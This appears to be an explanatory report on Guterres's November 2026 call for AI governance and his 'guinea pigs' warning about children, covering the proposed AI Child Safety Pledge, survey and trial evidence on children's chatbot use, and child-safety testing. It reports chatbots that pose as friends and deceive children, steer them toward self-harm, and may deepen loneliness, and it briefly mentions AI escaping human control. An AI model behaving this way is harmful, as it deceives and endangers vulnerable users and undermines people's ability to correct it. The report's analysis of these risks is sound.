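# António Guterres's November 2026 call for AI governance and his warning about children

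## What Guterres said in November 2026

On 10 November 2026 António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, called for mechanisms to govern artificial intelligence (AI) before it escapes human control. He also warned that children face such technologies "like guinea pigs", without guarantees of protection. The Spanish news agency EFE reported this from Paris, and the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color published the report as *Guterres pide gobernanza para la IA* (2026).

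No UN transcript or recording of the remarks has been found, so the only available source is a translation by the news agency EFE. In its lead sentence, EFE put only two words in quotation marks, "como cobayas" (Spanish for "like guinea pigs"). The agency paraphrased the clauses about missing guarantees and about AI escaping human control, so it is unclear whether Guterres himself used the word "escape".

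The statement joins two worries that people often discuss separately. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. That worry mostly concerns future systems and the most capable present ones. The worry about children concerns products already on their phones, some of them not very advanced. A government could address either worry without addressing the other. Guterres connects them through the speed of AI's release. He had argued in July that companies were releasing the technology faster than anyone, including its builders, could keep up with.

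In Paris, EFE reported, Guterres called in general terms for timely AI governance. He had been more specific in his July speech in Geneva, where he proposed three rules for AI systems that children can access.

### Governance, chatbots and frontier AI

AI governance covers the laws, standards, institutions and voluntary commitments that shape how AI is built and used, from acts of parliament to companies' published promises. Someone who calls for "governance" has not yet said which of these they want. The UN has for some years considered AI governance to be lacking. In 2024, an advisory body that Guterres had set up described a large global deficit in AI governance in a UN report.

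The technology most at issue for children is the chatbot, a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. Current chatbots run on large language models, which are networks of artificial neurons trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train them further to hold a useful conversation. The model generates a new reply to each message, so no one at the company has written or read the reply before the user sees it. Unlike a toy manufacturer, who can inspect the toy a child will hold, a chatbot developer can check only a sample of the conversations a child might have.

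A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system designed or used as a friend, partner or confidant. This includes a general-purpose assistant built for homework and email if a teenager uses it as a companion. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. This report follows the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child in defining a child as anyone under 18. The definition covers both a six-year-old with a talking toy and a seventeen-year-old with a chatbot boyfriend, who face different dangers.

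### The Paris Peace Forum

Guterres probably made the remarks to the Paris Peace Forum, a yearly meeting of governments, international organisations, companies, philanthropies and civil society groups. He addressed its opening session by video on 10 November, according to *Paris Peace Forum urges global cooperation amid rising pressures on multilateralism* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The timing is consistent with this, since the programme in the Paris Peace Forum's *2026 Forum* (2026) scheduled the opening session for 9:00 to 9:30, and EFE's dispatch appeared about three hours later.

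The content matches EFE's report less well. Xinhua reported that Guterres spoke about sovereignty, cooperation and a multipolar world grounded in international law, but its account doesn't mention AI or children. This may be because the reporter left that passage out, or because Guterres sent a separate message to the summit on children that the forum was holding alongside its main sessions.

If the remarks come from the opening video, he may have made them in French. Xinhua's French-language report, *Le Forum de Paris sur la paix appelle à la coopération* (2026), quotes a few phrases in French. It quotes him calling sovereignty "un principe cordial" (a cordial principle) of the UN Charter, where he almost certainly said "cardinal". An error in such a short quotation is a reason to be cautious about any agency's exact wording, including EFE's.

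The forum first met in 2018, and the 2026 edition was its ninth. It ran on 10 and 11 November under the theme "From sovereignty to cooperation", with more than 350 speakers in some 80 sessions. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, created it, but it is legally an association funded by companies, foundations and states, as Aristegui Noticias' *Macron sitúa la protección de menores ante la IA* (2026) explains. It has no power to make rules. Leaders go there to announce initiatives and find partners for them.

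The Child Summit was new. PMNCH's *Women's, Children's and Adolescents' Health (WCAH) at the Paris Peace Forum 2026* (2026), a briefing from a global health partnership, lists the summit's five priorities as maternal and child health, nutrition, education, protection, and mental wellbeing, with digital technology included only under the last. Technology got more attention than that on the day, largely because Macron wanted it to. His office had told reporters beforehand that France did not want AI in children's hands until someone had evaluated and tested it, and The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) reported a French declaration to that effect. The forum launched a broader Children First Declaration the same day. Catherine Russell, the head of the UN children's agency UNICEF, told the summit that "technology is reshaping childhood faster than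 safeguards can keep pace" (*Unicef Executive Director Catherine Russell Remarks At the Paris Peace Forum*, 2026). If Guterres was addressing the forum, he was joining a campaign that its host was already running.

### From "test subject" to "cobayas"

Guterres had used a plainer version of the comparison almost nine months earlier, in February, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, where his term was "test subject". Children were one of several themes in that speech. LatestLY's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) led with his demand that AI add to what workers can do and not replace them.

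By the summer, the test subject in Guterres's warning had become a guinea pig. On 6 July he opened the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, a meeting of all UN member states. *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* quotes him as saying there, "No child should be a guinea pig for unregulated AI." EFE translated the phrase that day as "conejillo de indias", in ABC Color's *La ONU propone un pacto mundial para proteger a los niños* (2026). The Swiss agency ATS used "cobaye", in La Télé's *Guterres propose un pacte ONU pour la sécurité des enfants* (2026). In November EFE switched to "cobayas". Spanish speakers use both terms for the animal and for a human test subject, so the change may mean nothing, but "cobayas" would come naturally to a translator working from French.

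More importantly, Guterres said in Geneva what *should not* happen to children, whereas in Paris, if EFE reported him correctly, he said what *is* happening to them. Hardly anyone would dispute the Geneva statement, but the Paris one is a factual claim that could be false. He had come close to making it in July, when he told the delegates that an experiment was under way on whole societies "without a plan and without consent". But there he was speaking of everyone, and he still used "should" when he spoke of children.

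In Geneva, Guterres argued that societies have not taken a precaution with AI that they take with far simpler products. He said they test every toy and keep medicines from children until someone has proved them safe, but AI reached children's lessons, friendships and "most private questions" before anyone had asked what it would do to them. He named three harms that he said were already visible: machines that pose as friends and deceive children, systems that steer children toward self-harm, and sexual abuse images that anyone can make at the touch of a button.

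The comparison to guinea pigs is loose. Researchers record what happens to a laboratory guinea pig, while Guterres's complaint is closer to the reverse, that children are using these products and too few people are keeping records. Medicines and toys are also a slightly odd pair. Regulators generally require clinical trials before they approve a medicine, while a toy has to meet published standards on matters such as small parts and toxic paint, which is a much lighter burden. Guterres did not say which of the two AI should resemble.

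### The AI Child Safety Pledge

From that argument Guterres went straight to a proposal. He called for an AI Child Safety Pledge, made up of three rules that he described as simple and that would cover "any system a child can reach":

- **Prove it is safe:** a company would have to put its AI system through child-specific safety testing, and accept independent oversight, before opening it to children.
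- **Zero tolerance for sexual abuse:** companies would have to stop their AI from producing sexual images of children, and to find, report and take down any that appear.
- **Never leave a child in crisis alone:** if a young user seems distressed, the system would have to break off the conversation and put them in touch with a person who can help.

Child-specific safety testing means testing, before and after release, how a system behaves with users who are or seem to be children. Independent oversight means checking by a body that the developer does not control and cannot overrule. Guterres did not define either term or say who would do the overseeing or what counts as a sign of distress.

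The phrase "any system a child can reach" covers more than products made for children. Any child with a browser can reach a general-purpose chatbot on the open web, or an image generator that requires only an email address. Read literally, then, the rules cover most consumer AI, unless a company can reliably keep children out.

The rules also cover his list of harms unevenly. Abuse images have their own rule, and self-harm falls mainly under the rule about crisis, but no rule specifically addresses machines that pose as friends. A companion chatbot could produce no sexual images and refer every distressed child to a person, yet still encourage a lonely twelve-year-old to spend six hours a day with it. The testing rule is the only part of the pledge that could catch this, and only if testers looked for it.

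The English term for the proposal was "pledge", and Guterres described promises that companies would make. Some coverage used weightier terms that could suggest a treaty between states. EFE's Spanish report called it a "pacto internacional", ABC Color's headline called it a world pact, and La Télé called it a "pacte ONU". The next day, a group of states brought together by France launched a coalition on children's rights and AI. The French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* announced that the pledge would be part of the coalition's work.

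### What a Secretary-General can and cannot do

The pledge, as Guterres announced it, is voluntary, even though he phrased parts of it with "must". A company usually chooses the wording of a voluntary commitment and can usually withdraw it. If it breaks its word, it may lose customers or face awkward questions, and in some countries a consumer regulator can pursue it for misleading the public. A binding law applies whether or not the company agrees, and a court or regulator can impose fines or order a product off the market. A treaty binds the states that join it, and it generally binds companies only once those states have written it into their own law.

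The UN Charter makes the Secretary-General the organisation's chief administrative officer. He can speak in public, convene meetings and expert groups, put proposals to member states, and bring threats to international peace before the Security Council. He cannot pass a law, inspect a laboratory, fine a company or order a product withdrawn. Even the General Assembly, where all 193 member states sit, mostly issues recommendations.

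Guterres's office lets him do little more than make requests and recommendations, and his Geneva speech was typical. He called for the child safety pledge and promised to submit recommendations to the General Assembly for a global AI fund. He also invited states to nominate centres for a training network, and more than 20 did. Two weeks earlier he had asked every major AI company to publish the carbon, water and land footprint of its systems, and he reported that a few had taken first steps. "I invite all to go much further," he added.

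Guterres's speeches have had some effect. He raised AI in his first address to the General Assembly in 2017, when by his own count only two other leaders mentioned it. The timeline in UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* shows what followed. His advisory body called for global governance of AI in 2023, and in 2024 two UN agreements, the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact, supplied the mandate for it. By the summer of 2026 there was a Scientific Panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence, and the Dialogue had met for the first time. States had to agree to all of this, but he had spent years asking them. But none of the panels, compacts and meetings produced in those nine years can compel a company to do anything.

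Global Issues' *Choose peace over chaos, Guterres urges as he sets out final-year priorities* (2026) notes that 2026 is the final year of Guterres's tenure, so he made the Paris statement with about seven weeks left to press the point. He also kept speaking about AI safety. EcoPortal's *António Guterres pide establecer un marco de cooperación* (2026) covers his remarks on it at a summit in Bridgetown, and Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports the one-year deadline he wanted for safeguards.

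Such requests can make slow progress even when strongly worded, as his campaign against autonomous weapons shows. In 2023 Guterres urged states to conclude a treaty by 2026 against weapons that select and kill people without human control. In Geneva in July he called such machines "morally repugnant" and demanded that international law ban them. On 24 November, with five weeks left in 2026, he addressed the Security Council and again called for negotiations to begin, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

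## Are children being experimented on? The evidence on use and effects

The image of an experiment was in circulation before Guterres took it to Geneva. Six days earlier, UNICEF's *Children are adopting AI technologies more than three times faster than adults* (2026), a statement that the agency issued ahead of the same meeting, contained the line "a generation is growing up inside a global experiment". Whether the line is true depends on what one takes it to claim. At least four claims sit inside the comparison, and most of them could be true without the others:

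- Many children use AI.
- Nobody established how it affects children before they began using it.
- Neither the children nor their parents gave meaningful consent.
- Some of the children come to harm.

Even if all four hold, children's use of chatbots isn't an experiment in the ordinary sense. A researcher who tests a drug on children first writes a protocol, then gives the drug to some of them but not to a control group, and compares the two. Nobody has done this with chatbots on anything like the scale at which children use them. Comparing children to laboratory animals also leaves out what the child gains. A laboratory animal gets nothing from the trial, whereas a pupil stuck on a chemistry problem at ten in the evening may get a good explanation. Guterres acknowledged this in Geneva when he spoke of a child who keeps learning after school "with a tutor that never tires".

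One can reply that the missing protocol is the problem. A drug trial normally has an ethics committee, a rule for stopping early and someone accountable for injuries. If a chatbot slowly weakened the reading skills of a tenth of its young users, it isn't clear who would notice. This reply seems right, because without records nobody can tell a slow, widespread harm from no harm at all. The lack of records is a fair complaint whether or not AI damages children, but it is not evidence of damage.

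Software companies often run controlled tests on their users, showing different versions of a product to different groups. These tests have control groups and careful records, but they tend to measure whether people stay longer or come back, not what a paediatrician would measure, and the results mostly stay inside the company. When children are among the users, the comparison to an experiment is closer to literally true than it first appears.

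Another worry is that the comparison also applies to television and social media, which nobody tested on children first either. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey report from an American advocacy group that reviews media and technology for families, cites a Pew figure that 73% of American teenagers who were online used social networks by 2009. People who regret how social media turned out will take the parallel as support for Guterres, while those who think the alarm about it was overdone will want data on AI before they worry.

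### How many children use AI, and for what

UNICEF's headline figure of 20 million children comes from its brief *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026), which draws on household surveys in Armenia, Brazil, Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Jordan, Mexico, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Pakistan and Serbia. In each country, interviewers questioned about 1,000 children aged 12 to 17 who use the internet and about 1,000 parents or caregivers. Depending on the country, between 18% and 50% of the children had used generative AI (systems that produce text or images on request) at least once. UNICEF reached its total by scaling up these shares with UN population figures and estimates of how many children are online.

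The 20 million figure covers only ten countries. It counts a child who tried ChatGPT once the same as a child who talks to it every night, and it leaves out everyone under 12. The surveys ended in early 2025, so the figure was more than a year old when UNICEF published it and is almost certainly too low by now.

In the title of its statement, UNICEF says children are adopting AI "more than three times faster" than adults, which is less careful than the wording of the brief. Interviewers asked whether people had ever used AI, and on average 38% of children and 12% of parents or caregivers had. Those figures don't show how fast either group adopted it. Parents of teenagers also don't represent adults in general, who include many students and office workers in their twenties. The "1 in 10" in the statement who take their worries to AI are one in ten of the children who use AI, or roughly 4%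 of the children surveyed.

Newer evidence is available for the United States. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of teenagers and their parents. Common Sense Media ran a survey in March 2026 and published another in October. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) summarises the October survey. The JED Foundation, a mental-health organisation, surveyed pupils in schools across the country, and NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports the results.

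| Source | Who answered | Have used AI | Personal or emotional use |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNICEF | Internet users aged 12–17 in ten countries, to early 2025 | 38% (generative AI) | 11% of users sought advice about worries |
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 US teens aged 13–17, autumn 2025 | 64% (chatbots) | 12% got emotional support or advice |
| Common Sense Media | 1,204 US children aged 9–17, March 2026 | 86% (any AI), 67% (chatbots) | 37% of users discussed feelings or personal problems |
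| Youth AI Safety Institute | 1,211 US children aged 9–17, published October 2026 | 65% (in free time) | No figure |
| JED Foundation, in NPR | 5,500 US pupils aged 9–17, published October 2026 | 90% (chatbots) | Nearly two-thirds, on a broad definition |

The shares in the third column differ partly because the sources count different things as AI. Common Sense Media's 86% includes children who have only seen the AI summaries that now appear above search results, and 75% of the children had seen those summaries.

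The last column, on emotional use, is more troublesome because its figures run from about one teenager in eight to nearly two in three, and teenagers can't have changed that much in a year. Pew asked teenagers whether they had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot. The JED figure includes pupils who use chatbots for schoolwork and also as companions, or when they feel stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. A fifteen-year-old from Texas told NPR that before a chemistry test he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. JED's count would include him, but he might well have answered no to Pew. Quoting only one of these surveys can make emotional use look either marginal or very common.

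The survey results are more consistent for ordinary uses. Of the teenagers Pew surveyed, 57% had used chatbots to look for information, 54% for schoolwork and 47% for fun, and about three in ten used them daily. One in ten did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. In the ten countries UNICEF surveyed, homework was the most common use, at 60% of users, and about a quarter used AI for translation.

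Children don't seem especially fond of AI. In the October survey, only 11% of the teenagers who used AI said they enjoyed it "a lot". Mann, the research director who wrote up the results for the Youth AI Safety Institute, reports a wider gap between use and enjoyment for AI than for any other screen medium in the survey. When asked which platform they couldn't live without, 4% of the children named ChatGPT. These findings don't fit well with the idea that AI hooks children, but in the March survey 42% of daily users said that going a month without it would be hard.

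### What anyone knew beforehand, and who agreed

Guterres said that AI reached children before anyone had asked what it would do to them. That is a little too strong, because people asked almost at once, though they had no answers. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than two years later, seven in ten American teenagers had used some form of generative AI, according to Common Sense Media, citing its earlier research. Researchers ran the best-known school trial in the autumn of 2023 and posted their results in July 2024. By then, most of the teenagers the results might have warned had already used generative AI.

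Much of the research since then has been small and short. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-examined 44 studies of ChatGPT and learning performance from a meta-analysis. In 31 of them, the teaching lasted eight weeks or less, and the typical group had about 36 students. *The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay by a critic of AI in schools, cites a Stanford review of more than 800 studies of AI in education, only 20 of which used methods that can establish cause and effect.

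Evidence is also scarce for products already in classrooms. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026), a review article, names Khan Academy's Khanmigo as perhaps the most prominent and notes that very few efficacy studies of such systems exist. As recently as September 2026, *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), a randomised trial of an AI tutor for British science exams, described itself as the first of its kind for written exam answers. So the claim that nobody established the effects first is true, and for most products nobody has done so since.

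Consent is harder to judge, because people normally buy or download a consumer product without giving informed consent. A sixteen-year-old who opens ChatGPT to outline an essay has chosen to do so, and her parents could object. If that counts as consent, the complaint is weak for older teenagers whose parents know what their children are doing.

Parents often don't know that their children use chatbots. About half of the parents in Pew's survey said their teenager used them, while 64% of the teenagers said they did. In UNICEF's countries, at least three in four parents had never used AI themselves, so they would have struggled to judge what they were agreeing to. Popular chatbots generally set a minimum age of 13, yet 36% of American nine-year-olds and 55% of eleven-year-olds had used one, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute. Children who search the web may also get an AI summary without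 choosing to use AI.

In Common Sense Media's March survey, 71% of children knew that a chatbot's maker might use what they typed to improve the system, but only 35% knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones, and 44% said that no parent had ever talked to them about using AI safely. Academic researchers work under a stricter standard than chatbot companies. Chung and colleagues obtained an ethics board's approval and the participants' informed consent even to vary the order of practice problems for pupils in Taipei. A company would generally need neither such approval nor consent to change how its chatbot talks to the same pupils.

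### Learning with and without the chatbot

The best evidence on effects concerns schoolwork, probably because schools already measure it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports a randomised trial at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part in four mathematics sessions of ninety minutes each. Some pupils practised without AI. Others used a plain chatbot running on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A third group used the same model with instructions to give teacher-designed hints and withhold the answers. Afterwards, everyone took a test without help.

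The pupils with the plain chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on the test. Those with the tutoring version solved 127% more of the practice problems and did no better or worse on the test than those without AI. These figures are from KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), suggested that pupils had used the plain chatbot as a "crutch". Pupils who had used AI overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine.

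The tutoring version removed the loss, but the trial does not prove that good design solves the problem. Pupils' success at practice more than doubled, yet they did no better on the test, so a company that reports how well children do while using its product tells parents very little about what they have learned. The trial was also short and covered one subject in one school, and pupils sat the test in the same session as the practice. An effect seen within ninety minutes might wear off as pupils get used to the tool, or it might build up.

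In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) present evidence that the harm to learning builds up over time. They followed 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12, at nine schools in one county in central China, for up to 30 months. They compared the change in each AI user's scores after the month of first use with the change over the same months among pupils who never used AI. Six months after pupils started using it, their homework marks had risen by 18% and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their marks in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Losses on the entrance exams for high school and university reached 24% and 18% respectively, but only after about two years, long after most trials would have ended.

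The paper attributes the damage to copying. About four in five of the AI users finished their homework faster than the quickest pupils without AI and got high marks for it, but did badly in exams. AI users who still spent as much time on homework as non-users had similar exam results to them. The losses were larger for younger pupils, boys and high achievers.

The losses are so large that it is fair to ask how far to believe them. Monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely scores spread), enough to take a pupil from the middle of the class to around the 8th percentile. Strömberg and colleagues point out that averaging over many subjects inflates the number, and that the fall is about half as large when measured subject by subject, which would still take the middle pupil to around the 24th percentile. For comparison, Contractor and Reyes (2026), in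 *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, cite a median effect of 0.10 standard deviations across 747 randomised trials of educational programmes.

The Chinese pupils also chose for themselves whether to use AI, rather than being assigned at random. In June 2025 they reported when they had started, using their memory and the registration dates in their apps. The method works only if users and non-users would have changed in parallel without AI. If a boy starts using a chatbot in the same month that he loses interest in school, the calculation attributes the effects of both to the chatbot. Fast homework with high marks is good evidence that he copied, but it doesn't show that he would have kept up without copying. However, around 80% of the pupils had taken up AI by the end, and it is hard to believe that so many lost interest in school for unrelated reasons. The loss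 from AI is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

*The 50 Percent Problem* takes a harder line, arguing that the study shows AI harms about half of all pupils and helps none. One objection is that pupils who kept up their study time did fine, so the fault lies in how people use the tool. The essay replies that hardly anyone used it that way for long. Strömberg told its author that only 20 AI users had ever averaged 75 minutes on their homework, each in a single month. That seems a fair point about pupils left to themselves, but it is weaker evidence about what a school could do if it took charge of the tool.

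Schools and developers have tried this, with modest gains. In the Taipei trial, 770 high-school students took a five-month Python course in 2025. All of them used the same chatbot, which held back answers until a student had made an effort. For half of them, an algorithm also used their chats and attempted solutions to judge what they could manage and choose the next practice problem. The rest worked through a fixed sequence. Students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI, roughly equivalent to moving from the 50th to the 56th percentile. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can help developers design an AI tutor but can't show whether students learn more with one than without.

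*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi, compared AI tutoring with human tutoring among 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Pupils guided by the model solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those who had only human tutors. AI tutoring that works as well as a human tutor would matter a great deal to families who can't afford one. But this was a small exploratory trial, run by the companies that made the product.

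Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 experiments on AI and learning, several of them with secondary pupils, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.08 to 0.29. In their own trial, which included only adults, 211 American undergraduates had 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it. Those allowed to use ChatGPT scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test straight afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later, though the later difference might be due to chance. Most of the AI users had asked it to explain things. The few who had it write the essay handed in better essays but had no advantage a week later.

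AI helps people learn in some studies and does serious damage in others, and both sets of findings may be right. In the Middlebury College laboratory, 61% of the AI users worked with the chatbot and 9% had it do the work. Among the Chinese pupils who used AI, at home with a lot of homework and no supervision, about 81% appear to have had it do the work. The important question for children is which group teenagers resemble on an ordinary weeknight. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) points to a mixture. Of the American teenagers who use AI, 63% said they got answers to schoolwork from it, some copying them outright and others reworking them, and 66% said it helped them understand the work. Blocking the tools at school was only partly effective, since 59% of the teenagers who had run into a block switched to a device of their own.

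The teenagers in Pew's survey were fairly positive about using chatbots for schoolwork. A quarter of all those surveyed called them extremely or very helpful, and only 3% found them of little or no help, though the Turkish pupils' overconfidence is a reason to discount these ratings. UNICEF is concerned that children without access to AI miss its benefits. Its brief also warns parents against restricting too much, because children whose parents limit what they do online are less likely to have used AI. That would be true whether AI helped or harmed children, so it isn't evidence of either.

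### Companionship and loneliness

Evidence about companion chatbots is much thinner, and the dominant figure is the share of teenagers who have tried one. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reported that a large majority of Americans aged 13 to 17 had done so. *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, a summary from California's school boards association (CSBA), gives the exact share as 72%, with 52% using companions at least a few times a month and 13% daily.

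The 72% figure depends on a wide definition. The survey, of 1,060 teenagers in April and May 2025, described companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), and this included ChatGPT if a teenager used it that way. Slides by Robb, the study's lead author, show that the questionnaire told respondents to leave out homework helpers. Even so, the figure is hard to reconcile with Pew's. That autumn, 64% of teenagers of the same ages told Pew that they used chatbots for any purpose, and 16% had had casual conversations with one. It seems safest to treat 72% as an upper limit, and to suppose that a much smaller group has the sort of regular companionship that worries people.

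Some children in that group seem attached to AI. CBS News reported that in the same 2025 survey, 31% of teenagers found talking to AI companions at least as satisfying as talking to friends, and 33% had discussed something serious with AI instead of a person. Half said they distrusted its advice. By March 2026, a quarter of the children who discussed their feelings with AI told Common Sense Media that it sometimes understood them better than most people did.

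Children who use AI more often are more likely to feel lonely. In the March survey, 54% of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used AI less than once a month or never. The JED Foundation's researchers found that pupils who used AI when in distress were more likely to report poor wellbeing and past suicidal thoughts.

None of this shows that chatbots make children lonely or ill. Lonely children may go looking for someone to talk to. Kayla Anderson, who leads research at JED, told NPR that the data can't show which causes which. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina who wasn't involved in the survey, thinks, based on preliminary data, that unhappy children may seek out AI and that the AI may then make things worse.

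The effect could also be positive. In the March survey, 40% of the children who used AI had practised conversations or social skills with it, and the share was higher among those who found it hard to make friends. A shy thirteen-year-old who rehearses asking someone to sit with her at lunch may go on to ask, or she may enjoy the rehearsal enough to put off asking. Researchers can't tell which happened by surveying her only once.

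There seem to be no published trials that randomly assign minors to a companion chatbot and then track their friendships. An ethics board would have to approve giving lonely children a product that might deepen their loneliness. Researchers could instead help some existing users cut down and see whether they fare better. For now, the randomised evidence on chatbots and loneliness comes from adults, as in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). Most adults have already learned how to make and keep friends, so it would be rash to assume that their results, good or bad, apply to twelve-year-olds.

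### Rare harms, long-term effects and young children

Some harm to children is evident without a controlled trial. When a classmate uses an app to turn a girl's photograph into a fake nude, the cause is clear. Families have also blamed chatbots for suicides, where the cause is far harder to establish. Less serious incidents are common. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 17% of the children who used chatbots said that one had shown or told them something that wasn't OK for their age, and only a third of those children had told an adult they trusted.

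Trials of the usual size are too small to detect the rarest and worst outcomes. If researchers follow 1,000 children and see no case of some grave harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, 60,000 of UNICEF's 20 million users would be harmed, and average test scores could still rise.

Nobody has been able to study long-term effects, because the products are too new. A child who was nine when ChatGPT appeared is now about thirteen. The Chinese data cover 30 months, a long period for this field but only a small part of a childhood, and they end in June 2025. The software has changed a good deal since then. Strömberg and colleagues found that the loss from five months of AI use shrank from around 25% in early 2023 to around 16% by the end of their data, perhaps because pupils or teachers were adapting. *The 50 Percent Problem* predicts that AI agents, which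 can complete a whole assignment with hardly any involvement from the student, will have the opposite effect. Neither paper has data on the systems children are using at the end of 2026.

There is almost no evidence on young children. Pew's respondents start at 13, UNICEF's at 12 and Common Sense Media's at 9, and the school trials took place in secondary schools, so none of these figures cover a six-year-old who talks to an AI toy. There is almost as little evidence on emotional use in poorer countries. UNICEF's *Skills for an AI world* cites a survey in Italy, where over 40% of those aged 15 to 19 turn to AI when they are sad or anxious or have a big decision to make, but for low- and middle-income countries it has only unpublished research hinting that such use is "not insignificant".

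## Testing AI for child safety before release

The first rule of the AI Child Safety Pledge, "Prove it is safe", would make companies supply some of this missing evidence before children use a product. Before Guterres asked for this, a UN joint statement on AI and children's rights had called for independent testing before launch, according to 5Rights Foundation's *Leaders recommit to protecting children's rights at first UN AI Summit*. 5Rights, a charity that campaigns for children's rights online, also coordinated an appeal before the Geneva meeting, described in its *100 organisations call for mandatory safety testing of AI used by children*. The more than 100 signatories included Save the Children and Amnesty International.

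"Testing" could mean studying a product's effects on children, as the Turkish and Chinese school studies did, or studying its behaviour, for instance whether it encourages a lonely ten-year-old to keep secrets from her parents. A company can check behaviour in a few days before release, but effects take longer to measure, since the losses on the Chinese entrance exams took about two years to reach their full size. Nearly all current child-safety testing examines behaviour, so a chatbot could pass and still leave its users worse at mathematics.

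### How medicines and toys reach children

Guterres's claim that no medicine reaches a child until someone has proved it safe is too strong. A company tests a new medicine in the laboratory and on animals, then on a few dozen people, then on hundreds or thousands, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment. A regulator reviews the results and approves the medicine for a particular condition, dose and group of patients. The medicine doesn't have to be harmless. Chemotherapy makes children very ill, and regulators approve it because the cancer is worse. Doctors also lawfully prescribe children many drugs that companies have tested only on adults.

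Toy testing is much quicker. In the United States, an accredited laboratory tests samples against the published standards. The maker then certifies that the toy complies and can sell it without agency approval or a trial of how it affects children's development.

Tech Policy Press' *We Make Sure Kids’ Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?*, an opinion piece, says American agencies test children's medicines and toys, and calls for the same standard for AI. Manufacturers and the laboratories they hire do most of that testing, while the agencies set the rules and check the results. This division of work is a more useful precedent for AI, because no regulator could test every chatbot itself. The piece also mentions car crash tests. An institute funded by American insurers publishes safety ratings, and carmakers have improved their cars to score better, although the institute can't stop the sale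 of cars that score badly.

Chatbots differ from all of these products in at least three ways. Most obviously, they have no fixed use. A regulator approves an asthma drug for asthma, but a child can ask the same chatbot about fractions, her parents' divorce and how to lose ten kilos by summer.

Unlike an approved drug, a chatbot can also change after release. A company may replace the model behind it several times a year, and the replacement may be worse for children. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports results from KORA, an open-source benchmark, or standard set of tests for comparing models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored nearly 40 points higher than the older GPT-4o, but the later GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.2. Scores fell by roughly 11 points across three successive releases of xAI's Grok.

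A chatbot can give two children different answers to the same question because the software picks its words partly at random. This variability became an issue when Common Sense Media gave the AI features in Google Search its lowest rating in July. Google objected that it couldn't reproduce the findings, according to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026). Common Sense Media replied that such variability is itself a fault when the stakes are high. That is a fair reply where a child is in danger, but the variability also makes a disputed result harder for anyone else to check.

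### A test, step by step

Before a company releases a chatbot that thirteen-year-olds will use, its testers have to decide what counts as harm, which depends on age. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) gives the example of a child who asks how babies are made. A medically accurate answer with adult sexual detail would be wrong for an eight-year-old, though a sixteen-year-old might need some of that detail. The paper's benchmark covers ages 7 to 11. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) tested models separately for ages 7 to 12 and 13 to 17, and *SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025) added an age band for children up to 6. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed list for teenagers so far. Its 22 criteria, developed with twelve clinicians, range from noticing signs of self-harm to not posing as a doctor.

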